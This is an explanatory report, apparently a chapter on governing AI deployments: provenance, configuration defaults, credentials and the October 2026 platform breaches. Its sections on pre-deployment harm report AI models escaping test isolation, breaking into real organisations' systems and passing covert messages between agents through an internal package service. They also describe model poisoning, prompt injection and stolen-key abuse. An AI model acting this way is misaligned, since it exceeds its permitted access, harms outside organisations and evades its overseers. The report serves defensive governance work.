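PoisonGPT, a public demonstration, shows the same weakness in a finished model. Researchers altered a language model to give false answers about selected subjects, and it still passed standard benchmarks. If they had signed the file, the signature would have been valid. The insurer faces this risk with the weights it buys, because a vendor's signature confirms only that the weights came from the vendor, not how the vendor trained them.

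Zhang and colleagues' own example suggests that the greater danger comes before anyone signs anything. They assessed a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars and rated the likelihood of tampering for each of its 16 parts. Only the incoming images and the connection that carries them were rated "high". The other 14 parts, including the data stores, were rated "medium". These ratings are one team's judgments about one system, but they make sense for the insurer too. Claimants, doctors and repair shops all write text that ends up in its training data, so they could tamper with that data without a stolen credential.

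Signed provenance is still useful after data has been poisoned. If the insurer learns that one repair shop planted instructions in its invoices, the team can use the provenance to find which datasets contain those invoices and which model versions were trained on them. It can then return to an earlier version and retrain without those invoices. To prevent the poisoning, the team would have to screen the data before training and test the model on inputs an attacker is likely to choose.

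### When the provider updates a hosted model

So far, the insurer has held its own weights file. A company that sends text to a model hosted by someone else has no file to hash, and the provider can change the model overnight without changing its name.

The provider has the authority to deploy such an update to its own service, but the update also changes the customer's live application without anyone on the customer's side having approved it. The contract determines whether the customer has authorised the change. The Cloud Security Alliance's rule on customer authorisation covers only material changes, and a provider could reasonably consider a small improvement immaterial, although the customer may find that its summaries have become shorter and now omit dates.

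Providers' public documents help only a little. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must update its reports on a model if the model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Customers can learn of a change from an updated report, perhaps after the event, but the report gives them no chance to refuse it. A customer can get closer to an approval gate by choosing a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and running a fixed set of test claims before moving to the next version. Running the same tests every day can also detect unannounced changes.

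The insurer avoids the worst of this problem because it uses its own fine-tuned weights, but the platform provider can still update the filters and serving software around them.

### When someone edits the prompt

The system prompt for the claims summariser might include the instruction "Do not mention medical conditions unrelated to this claim." If the contractor's technician deletes that line from the gateway, the summaries start to include private details, although the hash of the weights stays the same. This is a change to a setting, but it is also a deployment by the definition above, because it changes what is live. An organisation that sends only new weights through its approval process will miss many of the changes that affect users.

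*Towards Secure MLOps* treats prompts as part of the pipeline's attack surface and warns that attackers may alter prompt registries as well as model registries. The controls on models are easy to apply to a prompt because it is a short file. The insurer can hash it, have two people sign it and set the gateway to accept only the approved text. The gateway can then attach the hashes of the prompt and the weights to each request, so that an investigator could see which combination produced a summary.

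A claims handler's unusual request does not count as a deployment, because it affects one answer and leaves the system unchanged. Documents for retrieval are harder to classify. New letters arrive every day, and nobody could formally approve each one. It seems more sensible to require approval for the rule that decides which documents enter the index, and to treat the documents themselves as untrusted input.

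### When a model retrains itself

Under continuous training, software can retrain and redeploy a model without a person approving each new version. The person who authorised the process has in effect approved every version that meets the conditions they set. If those conditions are vague, such as "deploy if accuracy does not fall", the authorisation covers almost any model, including one whose training data contains a few well-chosen poisoned records.

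Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the standard cautionary example, learned from public conversations on social media, and users who coordinated their messages quickly degraded its behaviour. When a model learns from unfiltered data in this way, the people who supply the data have some of the power to change the model that a deployment process normally reserves for staff.

Zhang and colleagues accept automatic retraining, provided the pipeline checks new data for poisoning, passes security tests before deployment and keeps earlier versions so that engineers can restore one. The automated system can sign each new version as its author, but a program that applies the author's own tests is a poor substitute for a second approver. A fraud detector that retrains every hour may still have to rely on automatic approval, within narrow limits. The insurer might retrain its summariser every month, which leaves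 time for a person to review each version.

### How OpenAI reviews a model before each stage

Hashes and signatures identify a model but don't establish whether it is safe enough for a wider group of users. AI laboratories have started to describe how they judge that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

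During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Before employees can use it for ordinary work, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), some tests check for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to measure how the model tends to behave.

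A model that passes can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. The company regards this as a major change in risk, which is a good reason to hold the first full review before staff use rather than wait for public release. The review before release adds safety tests, and reviewers also check the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

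Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company called the original framework, which dates largely from December 2023, obsolete for systems with autonomous hacking abilities. The same two bodies still appear in the November 2026 account, although 日本時事新聞 says only that the advisory group may check each stage.

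This arrangement keeps approval away from the engineers who built the model, but the executives who approve it also want a product to sell. The board committee is therefore the more important check, and there is some evidence that it has acted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site about OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

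A model can pass review and still have undetected faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Staff use thus served as a further test that put fewer people at risk. The insurer could do the same by giving a new summariser to five claims handlers before releasing it to everyone.

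### Models that cause harm before deployment

OpenAI's experience also shows the limits of making deployment the main checkpoint. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the models wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. They also reached the internet through it. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and had not deployed to customers or employees, so a review before staff use would have come too late.

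The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for models at its highest level of capability, whatever the plans for deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and feedback. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration it is working towards.

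Withdrawing a model also changes what is live, and may have to happen quickly. On 20 September 2026, a research agent exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

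The insurer's data team could shut down the summariser's endpoint, and the contractor could close the gateway. If a handler reports a leak on a Saturday night, one of them needs the system permissions to stop the service and clear authority to do so without waiting for Monday's approval meeting.

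## Configuration: who owns a setting and its default

Owning a setting involves three powers: choosing its value, being able to change it, and noticing when it drifts, that is, when the live value no longer matches the chosen one. Different parties can hold these powers. When the gateway has to be closed on a Saturday night, the contractor's technician has the permissions to change the setting, but the insurer decided that the gateway should normally be open, and a claims handler may have been the first to notice the leak. A party that holds only one of these powers can rarely keep the setting right on its own.

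Defaults make it harder to see who owns a setting. If nobody at the insurer ever opens the page that controls the platform's filters, the provider has in effect chosen how strict the filters are.

If the contractor built the gateway with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway product, different parties might hold the three powers for each of the summariser's settings.

| Setting | Chooses the value | Can change it | Likely to notice drift |
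|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's endpoint accepts traffic from the internet | Insurer's security team | Insurer's data team | Insurer, if it checks its cloud account |
| The gateway's administrator key | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor, or a stranger who tries the key |
| Strictness of the platform's filters | Platform provider, until the insurer sets its own value | Platform provider and insurer | Insurer, if it runs fixed test prompts |
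| How long the gateway keeps its logs | Insurer, through the contract | Contractor | Nobody, until the insurer asks for an old log |

The last row is the most awkward. If the technician shortens the retention period to save disk space, the summaries look the same and no handler complains, so the insurer could go a year without learning that the contractor had stopped following the contract.

### Misconfigurations and vulnerabilities

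A vulnerability is a flaw that makes software do something its makers did not intend, and they usually fix it by releasing a new version. A misconfiguration is a setting whose value leaves a system exposed even though the software works as designed, and anyone who can change that value can fix it.

One practical test of whether a weakness is a misconfiguration is whether the operator can fix it without upgrading. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) notes that replacing LiteLLM's example administrator key needs no upgrade, so leaving it in place is a misconfiguration.

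Whether a problem is called a vulnerability or a misconfiguration affects who gets a warning and who has to deal with it. A vulnerability usually receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that scanning tools use, and customers expect the maker to supply a patch. The catalogue has no entry for a misconfiguration on one company's server, so the operator has to find it.

Ray, an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work across many computers, was the subject of a long dispute over whether the vendor or the operator was responsible for securing access. One of its interfaces lets users submit code for a cluster to run. In 2023 security researchers reported that anyone who could reach this interface over a network could submit code without logging in, and the problem was listed in the CVE catalogue as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed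 that it was a flaw. Ray was designed to run users' code, and Anyscale had told operators to keep clusters inside a trusted network, so it considered an exposed cluster the operator's mistake. The entry stayed in the catalogue but was marked as disputed.

In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for months, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that the "disputed" label had kept the problem out of many scanners' results, so operators who relied on those tools got no warning.

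Anyscale was partly right, since an operator could block the attack by closing a network port. But the interface had no login to switch on, and only Ray's developers could add one. They added optional access tokens in version 2.52, released in November 2025, but left them off by default. For clusters on that version, a missing login is a misconfiguration in the ordinary sense. Operators still have to check the default in the release they run, because an upgrade can change it without changing their configuration files.

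LiteLLM's maintainers divide responsibility roughly as Anyscale did. According to The Hacker News, their security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing administrator key, as "explicitly not in scope". They also treat administrators as trusted. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz showed that an administrator could make the gateway forward requests to the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Wiz concedes that this feature arguably works as intended, and the issue has no CVE number or fix.

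A maker's severity rating can be fair and still depend on an assumption about how customers configure the product. CVE-2026-59821, a flaw in LiteLLM's tool for testing guardrails, let an administrator run code with full rights inside the gateway's container. The maintainers rated it 2.1 out of 10 for severity because an attacker would first need a high-privilege account. That requirement is a real obstacle if the administrator key is a long random string, but not if it is sk-1234, which anyone who has read the setup guide would know. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes attempts to use the exploit against gateways that still had a guessable key. Either a patch from the maintainers or a new key set by the operator would stop that attack.

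### What the counts of exposed systems measure

In February 2026, Wiz researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways, and 294 of them accepted the example key, sk-1234. The Hacker News reported the result in September.

Of the 294 gateways, 191 had no administrator key set, so they would have accepted any key. On the other 103, the operator had left the key from the setup guide unchanged. The 191 gateways lacked authentication because LiteLLM turned it on only when an administrator key was set. In versions before 1.82.0-stable, a gateway that started without a key gave every request full administrator rights.

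An administrator can read the credentials for every model provider the gateway uses, along with each prompt and reply that passes through it. If the insurer's contractor ran one of these gateways, a stranger could read claimants' medical reports as the handlers submitted them.

Unsafe values were common among the gateways visible to Shodan that month. The count does not give a rate for all LiteLLM installations, because it excludes gateways inside private networks. It also does not show how many of the 294 held real data or were already known to attackers. Some may have been honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers, and researchers have good reason to make a decoy accept a well-known key. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but judged that most were honeypots or test systems. The February share of 9.6% is therefore the best available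 figure, and it is not known whether the share has since risen or fallen.

A second count covers a wider range of software. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2%, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a credential before the web server handles a request.

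The other 98% were not necessarily open to anyone, since an application can check a key or show a login page after the web server has let the request through. Some operators also publish a model on purpose. The figure is better evidence that many endpoints lack one common layer of protection. Requiring a credential does not guarantee safety either. The 103 LiteLLM gateways with the guide's key required one, and would have passed a survey that checked only for that requirement.

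Both counts measure settings, not harm. 7ASecurity's *What Cloud Misconfiguration Looks Like in a Real Audit* (2026) makes a similar distinction about automated scanners, which flag each risky setting separately. A setting becomes exploitable when an attacker can use it as part of a route to something valuable. An open gateway that holds no credentials and has no access to other systems may be worth little to an attacker. The distinction is sound, although 7ASecurity sells the human testing it recommends over scanners.

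Attackers do look for these systems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft investigated on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers harvested credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on Wiz's own decoys, with tools adapted to the internals of each product. Decoys can't show how often attackers succeed against well-run systems, but they show that an operator shouldn't count on a new gateway going unnoticed.

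### Test environments left connected to the internet

AI laboratories' own safety testing provides a clear recent example of a setting that nobody fully owned. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets in sealed environments and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it. They got out through a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had needed an unknown vulnerability to escape their isolation in July. Anthropic also criticises its models' conduct at length, but that is a separate issue from who owned the connection.

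An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

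These explanations involve two different powers, deciding a setting's value and applying it. A misunderstanding suggests that the two companies never settled what the value should be. If the controls were not configured, the companies had agreed on the value and Irregular failed to apply it. OpenAI's account supports the second explanation in its own case. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the company described the tests as "intended to be isolated from the internet". Both explanations may be true of different tests. A written agreement would address a misunderstanding, while a check before each run would catch either problem.

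No check caught the problem. Anthropic says that steps such as carefully validating every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have exposed it sooner. It also says both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

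Anthropic discovered the error because OpenAI, on 21 July, disclosed an escape from earlier that month. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it told Irregular on 27 July. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

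That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The environment's owner or its customer could have noticed the problem at any point in the roughly six months between the earliest known incident and the first search.

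Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as the laboratories whose models were involved. EconoTimes reports that Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. Customers of a shared supplier such as Irregular can thus inherit the same mistake, and one customer's search can reveal it to the others.

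Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, and some models attacked the site. Irregular says it failed to spot the match when it designed the test, but warns that someone can also register a matching address later. Comparing the setting with its original value would not reveal this problem, because the setting itself would not have changed. Irregular plans to check its tests again before each run and to document each set-up with its customers.

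Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized Irregular's account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He argued that continuous checks would help only if the website had appeared after the test was designed, and Irregular did not say whether it had. He also objected that the company gave no dates or named owners for its corrective measures. The second complaint matters more for configuration, because a promise to check every environment is hard to rely on until a particular person has the job of checking and the authority to stop a run.

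### The case for secure defaults

Irregular's environment and LiteLLM's early versions were both open unless someone took a deliberate step to close them. Many security specialists would have the provider ship the safer value as the default instead. They argue that many customers never change a default, and that the provider knows the product better than most customers and can protect them all with one decision. They also argue that customers tend to notice when a value is too strict, because something stops working and they go looking for the setting, but may not notice when it is too loose, since an open gateway still answers requests normally.

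The LiteLLM count supports the first premise, but only for the careless customers it includes. A different default, with the gateway refusing to start without a key and rejecting the example value, would have kept all 294 off Wiz's list. LiteLLM's setup guide still used sk-1234 as its example key on 9 September 2026, although a comment beneath it advised choosing a long, random key instead. That is good advice, but it protects only operators who read it and change the key before going live.

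One objection to strict defaults is that they take time and money. A developer who wants to try a gateway briefly on a laptop may resent having to create a key, and may pick a rival product that starts without one. Private network connections and stored logs can also add to a customer's bill. The provider has a commercial reason to make first use easy, while the customer bears most of the loss from a break-in months later. Requiring a login, though, adds little time or expense, because software can generate a random key during installation and show it to the operator once.

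Privacy is a more serious objection to secure defaults for some settings, because the safer value isn't always obvious. A provider that turned on content logs for everybody would be making a privacy decision for its customers. Filters that send prompts to another service for inspection raise a similar problem. The argument for secure defaults is strongest where one value is safer in nearly every respect, as with requiring a key or blocking traffic from the internet.

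Customers may also have good reasons to want the riskier setting. Irregular argues that some cybersecurity tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model could do. If access is off by default, customers can still get it, but somebody has to ask and can record why. When companies test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, the test environment should now connect only to the model's own interface by default, and Anthropic and the tester discuss each exception. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, which would presumably make its tests less realistic.

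Strict defaults can weaken security if too many customers need exceptions. When a product is unusable until the operator opens a port, somebody will post the command that opens every port, and others will copy it. Providers therefore have to choose a default that most customers can use unchanged, and make a narrow exception as easy to set as a broad one.

A provider also has to decide what happens to existing customers. If a new version requires a token, applications that don't send one will stop working. The Cloud Security Alliance's rule that providers need explicit authorisation for material changes seems to cover this case. Ray's developers avoided the problem by making tokens optional, which left old clusters running and exposed. A common compromise is to apply the strict value to new installations and give existing customers a deadline to choose. Until then, the least attentive customers,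 whom a secure default was meant to help, remain on the old value.

### Reviewed code, organisation-wide rules and drift alarms

Whatever defaults the provider ships, the customer can manage its own settings in a way that reunites the three powers. Customers usually start by writing the settings in a text file and treating it like program code. For the summariser's endpoint, the file might contain a line that sets public access to "false". An engineer who wants to change that setting edits the file and explains why. A colleague reviews the edit, and an automated tool applies the approved version to the cloud account.

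The file shows which value the insurer chose, and its history shows who proposed and approved each change. The file is most useful if only the tool's account can change the live setting. If the data team can also change it in the platform's console, the file may soon be out of date. An emergency account is still necessary for changes outside working hours, but its use should trigger an alert, and someone should copy the change into the file or undo it on the next working day.

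A reviewer who sees the line an engineer changed can also easily overlook a required line that is missing. Lahav describes such an omission, in which nobody configured the isolation controls. An automated check can reject any file that leaves out a required setting. Anthropic uses automated review for changes to its infrastructure code. In spring 2026, it also froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included misconfiguration, and allowed them back only after repairs.

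An organisation-wide rule lets a central administrator forbid the wrong value across all the organisation's cloud accounts, so the setting doesn't depend on every team choosing correctly. AWS calls such rules service control policies. They cap permissions, so even an engineer with full administrator rights in one account can't perform a forbidden action there. The insurer could use one to stop anybody from removing the network restrictions around its models. Anthropic has done something comparable by setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

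These rules apply only within the organisation. Anthropic tightened its internal systems from April onwards, but it acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The insurer's cloud rules would likewise not affect a gateway in the contractor's account. To cover the gateway, the insurer would have to put its requirements in the contract and then test whether the contractor meets them, for instance by trying sk-1234 from outside once a week. That test takes a few seconds and needs no access to the contractor's systems, although the contract should permit it.

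Drift alarms provide the third power. They compare each live setting with the value in the approved file, either at regular intervals or whenever the administrative log records a change. If the two differ, the tool can alert somebody or restore the approved value itself. Automatic restoration is quick and suits settings such as public access. It is risky for a setting that an engineer may have changed on purpose during an incident, because the tool could reopen a gateway that the contractor had just closed.

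Such an alarm detects only departures from the approved value. If the approved file had left Irregular's environment connected to the internet, the live setting would have matched it and the alarm would not have gone off. Testing the setting's effect is more dependable. Before each run, a small program inside the environment tries to reach an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model itself look for a way out, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.

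Somebody also has to act on the alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in use longer. Alarms are harder to judge at Irregular, because its tests are simulated attacks and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the models legitimately do. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. The insurer's task is easier because its endpoint should never accept traffic from the internet. A single alert about that setting justifies waking somebody, provided that person has permission to change it back.

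## Access: whose action a credential stands for

In practice, anyone with the right credential can change a setting or call a model. A cloud platform cannot identify the person at the keyboard, so it treats a request as coming from the account that the key or token belongs to.

Authentication checks that a credential is genuine and belongs to a known account. Authorisation determines whether that account may perform the requested action. Attribution connects an action, usually afterwards, to the particular person, program or AI agent that took it.

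A system can authenticate and authorise every request correctly and still leave its owner unable to tell who made them. The insurer has this problem because its gateway uses its own credential for every handler's request. Suppose a handler uses the summariser one evening to read about a neighbour's illness. The platform correctly confirms that the credential is valid and that the gateway may call the model, but its access log shows only that the gateway made a call. A thief who had copied the gateway's credential would leave almost the same entry, perhaps with a different network address.

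Poor attribution also makes it harder to respond to an attack. If five programs share a stolen credential, revoking it stops all five, so staff may hesitate while the thief keeps using it. With a separate credential for each program, the insurer can revoke the stolen one and leave the other programs running.

### Three ways to call a model on Google's platform

On Google's Agent Platform, the authentication method a customer chooses determines how much the access log can show about a caller, once the customer has turned the log on. Google Cloud documents three methods.

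Application Default Credentials let a program use the identity of the person or environment running it. The log then records the caller's network address and individual identity, which may be a user account or a service account (an account for a program). Google recommends this method for live systems that need to attribute calls to particular users or programs.

A standard API key is a string that a program sends with each request. Google ties the key to one service account and attributes every call to that account, whoever made it. The log still records the network address.

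Express mode also uses an API key, but its requests go to endpoints outside any customer's project and produce no access log that the customer can read.

| Method | Identity in the customer's log | Network address | What the log would tell the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application Default Credentials | The user or program that made the call | Recorded | The gateway made the call |
| Standard API key | One service account for all callers | Recorded | Something that had the key made the call |
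| Express mode | None | None | Nothing |

Even the recommended method identifies the gateway, not the handler, because the gateway calls Google. To put handlers' names in Google's log, the gateway would have to make each call with the handler's own Google identity. Every handler would then need permission to call the model directly, and could bypass the gateway and any checks it performs. It is probably better to give the gateway a service account that nothing else uses, and have the gateway record each handler's name beside a request number that also appears in the platform's records. The insurer would still rely on the contractor to record the right name.

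With a standard API key, the insurer would know less. If the contractor's technician had pasted the same key into a test script, the log would attribute the script's calls and the gateway's calls to the same account. The network address might distinguish them, but not if the script and the gateway ran on the same machine.

Express mode's endpoints lie outside the insurer's project, so it probably couldn't reach the insurer's fine-tuned model. But a developer in a hurry might use it to test a prompt on one of Google's general models with a real medical report, and the insurer would have no access log of it.

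### Narrower credentials and separate identities

Least privilege means giving each credential only the permissions its job requires. The gateway only needs to call one endpoint, so a thief with its credential shouldn't be able to list other models, read the training data or create new keys.

A short lifetime also limits the damage. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the security company Entro exposed AWS credentials and recorded who tried them. The first attempt came 17 minutes after exposure on average, and nine minutes after in the fastest case. Few organisations could notice a leak and replace a key that quickly. A token that expires after an hour would still have given the first attacker about 43 minutes on average, but it would have been useless the next day. Expiry also makes old copies harmless, such as a key left in a code repository two years ago.

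Making credentials expire doesn't help much if an attacker can get new ones. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes intruders who used service accounts' token-creation privileges to make temporary credentials for more powerful accounts. Others used corporate users' credentials to generate new access keys, which let them avoid multi-factor authentication, the login check that requires a second proof of identity. Permission to create credentials therefore needs tighter control than permission to call a model.

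Usage limits cap the loss even when nobody notices a theft. A quota rejects calls above a set rate, a spending cap stops service at a set cost, and a region limit rejects calls that would run in regions the customer doesn't use. But an attacker can use up the quota and leave legitimate users without service. The insurer could tolerate that for a day, because its handlers can read claim files themselves. A hospital that relied on a model to sort urgent cases might prefer a high cap with an alarm set well below it.

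People, programs and AI agents should have separate identities because each calls for different controls. A program running overnight can't complete a second login step as a person can. A conventional program makes a fairly predictable set of calls, so unusual ones stand out. An agent chooses its own steps and may open a file that neither its developer nor its user expected. If it uses a person's account, the log can't show which of them opened the file. An agent can't be held accountable for its actions, so its identity also needs a named human owner.

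### When one agent calls another

Attribution becomes harder when agents pass work to each other. Suppose a handler called Priya asks a claims agent to prepare a settlement. The claims agent calls a records agent for the claimant's medical history, but the records agent opens the wrong person's file and sends the contents to a model.

If the records agent uses its own service account, the log shows which program opened the file but not the person it was working for. If the claims agent instead passes on Priya's credential, the log shows that Priya opened the file, though she never asked for it. This false attribution may be worse than none, because her employer could discipline her for it. The records agent would also gain every permission she has. With a shared API key, the log would identify neither Priya nor the agent.

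Google's documentation describes one caller identity and one network address for each call, which is too little to describe a chain of three participants. The agents could record the chain themselves. Each would act under its own identity and pass along a token that names Priya and her claim, and each would log both. The records agent would open a file only if it belonged to that claim and both Priya and the claims agent had permission to see it, so it would have refused in this example.

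The insurer's login system should issue and sign that token when Priya makes her request. If the claims agent could write the name itself, an attacker could use prompt injection to make it name somebody with wider permissions. Even a valid token shows only that Priya started the work. To find out why the records agent chose the wrong file, an investigator would need the content log, because the cause may be a sentence in a document the agent had read.

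### The breaches of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers broke into a series of AI developer platforms, which run models or host applications for customers. These platforms store customers' credentials, often including AI keys saved as environment variables, which are values that a platform passes to a program when it starts. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), published by Wiz, lists nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, plus three added by 3 November. One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

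Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind the attacks. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed access to credentials, Warp pointed to an outside supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. The public accounts agree more closely that the attackers targeted stored variables, especially those that give access to AI models. Attackers can sell such access for LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense. Some buyers may want it for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

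The danger of storing many customers' keys together was already apparent. In May 2026, SecurityWeek reported that hackers had broken into an AWS account belonging to Braintrust, which helps customers evaluate AI systems, and had probably gained access to the keys those customers used to call models.

Railway, which hosts applications, describes an attack on its systems in *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' programs. The attacker could then read files on the host machine, including a credential that the build servers used. Railway had meant this credential only to authorise completing builds, but an internal scheduling system treated anyone who presented it as a trusted client, and so exposed stored histories of other builds, with some of their variables. The attacker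 also used the credential to fetch a copy of Railway's source code, which made further weaknesses easier to find.

Least privilege failed here because some systems that received the credential did not restrict it to the narrow purpose Railway intended. An alarm about unusual calls reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the exploit. The engineer traced the calls to the build credential, and then to the build in which the attacker had escaped isolation. Railway replaced the credential at 17:28, but the attacker found another way in and stayed until the next morning.

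The attacker obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway could trace the intruder's calls to a credential, but two days after the attack began it still could not identify which stored values the intruder had recovered, according to *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company's first public notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), therefore advised all customers to replace every stored secret. Railway also asked AI providers to revoke keys, because a host that stores a customer's key usually cannot cancel it.

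TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* puts the unauthorised AI use on the stolen keys at roughly $740,000. OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models, declined to give refunds, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Customers could therefore have to pay for the breach at their host even if they had made no mistake with their own keys.

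### Credentials held by a supplier

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and suffered two breaches in October. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that on 6 October attackers used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They reached those machines the next day and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data.

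Uber's experience shows that authentication can reveal little about a caller. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises Uber's explanation that an attacker used valid credentials belonging to Fireworks, its vendor, to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never fired. An access log from that environment would presumably have attributed the activity to Fireworks, because the credentials stood for the vendor.

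The software company Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. David reports that those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. The key may have had a narrow purpose, but the credentials in the records had other powers. To know what a key can reach, an organisation has to check the contents of the files it opens as well as the key's permissions.

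Attribution can also put people's privacy at risk. The stolen data included chat transcripts from the workspace company Notion, affecting fewer than 1% of its workspaces. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), most of the affected workspaces' chats carried no label identifying their author or workspace. If Notion had sent a user's name with each transcript, the thief could have linked the chats to named people. When a supplier needs only the text, the customer should send nothing else and can keep the names in a separate record.

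### Thirty hours of calls on one stolen key

Read and McCarthy traced two business keys from one of these vendor breaches to their later misuse. Both gave access to Bedrock, AWS's managed model platform. In Case A, which they describe in most detail, the misuse took several days to become expensive.

Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody used the key from a home internet address to call Claude Fable 5.1. That call failed, but a second one, to Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded. Both were part of a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations. For the next four days the keys were used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently by an automated job that checked whether they still worked.

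On the fourth day, calls from a changing group of IP addresses went to one model after another, and all succeeded except those to Fable. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's quotas, and bulk traffic began 22 seconds later. Over the next 30 hours, the attacker made about 800,000 calls, roughly 7 a second, and about 90% succeeded. The key's policy allowed global routing, which spreads calls across AWS regions, so AWS rejected only about 6% for exceeding rate limits.

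Several parties could have interrupted the sequence.

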